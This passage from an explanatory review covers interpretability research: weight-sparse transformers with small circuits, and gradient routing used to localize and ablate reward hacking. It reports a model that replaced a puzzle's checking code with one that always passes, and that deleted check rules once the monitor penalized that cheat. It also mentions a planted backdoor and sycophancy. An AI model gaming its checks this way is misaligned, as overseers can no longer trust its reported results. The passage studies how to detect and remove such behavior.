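A more drastic approach makes the whole network sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

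Researchers tested models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, and for each one pruned the model to the smallest circuit that still performed well. Among models with equal overall performance on code, the circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models. The circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections. Two neurons detect the opening mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Ablating the circuits while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

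For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and is more capable, but it takes more computation because computers still process the zeros unless they have special software or hardware. Gao and colleagues call these models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable.

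A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in a dense model. It examined an existing sparse coding model and a small model trained on stories, so it advances the understanding of such models but does not scale them up. It also notes that one weight can belong to many circuits. Deleting a small circuit could therefore damage other behaviors.

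### Behaviors that nobody labeled

Confining a known behavior when some labels are missing is much easier than confining a behavior that nobody anticipated. In the Spanish and virology experiments, the unlabeled text was the same kind as the labeled text, which is when absorption should work best.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in an unintended way. They trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles that required it to write both a solution and the code that checks it. An automatic monitor could recognize only one cheat, which was to replace the check with one that always passes. When they penalized the attempts it flagged, the model stopped using that cheat but learned to delete a rule from the check instead, on about 26% of attempts.

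They then left the reward unchanged and used the monitor only to choose which neurons each attempt updated. Flagged attempts updated a removable set of neurons, and the other attempts updated both this set and a permanent one. Before the removable set was ablated, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts. Afterward it almost never cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. But the cheats that the monitor could not detect never became common, probably because the one it could detect already earned full reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the ablation can remove undetected cheats.

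Better evidence comes from six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, where unrecognized cheats did appear and the ablation greatly reduced them too. However, these cheats were closely related to the ones the monitor flagged. In one task, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually", which the monitor flagged, or "indeed", which it did not. Ward and colleagues warn that routing can fail if what the removable neurons learn from flagged cheats does not carry over to unflagged ones. Routing can also put useful skills in those neurons, and the ablation then deletes those skills.

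Routing can't confine a behavior unless at least some examples of it are labeled. If nobody identifies sycophantic replies in the training data, for example, the whole model learns from them. TopKLoRA and weight-sparse training don't need labels during training, so developers could discover a behavior later and then look for its circuit, provided they can reliably trigger it. So far, the evidence for this consists of one planted backdoor with a fixed reply and simple choices in small coding models. Sycophancy would be a much harder test because it takes many forms and relies on knowledge the model needs elsewhere.
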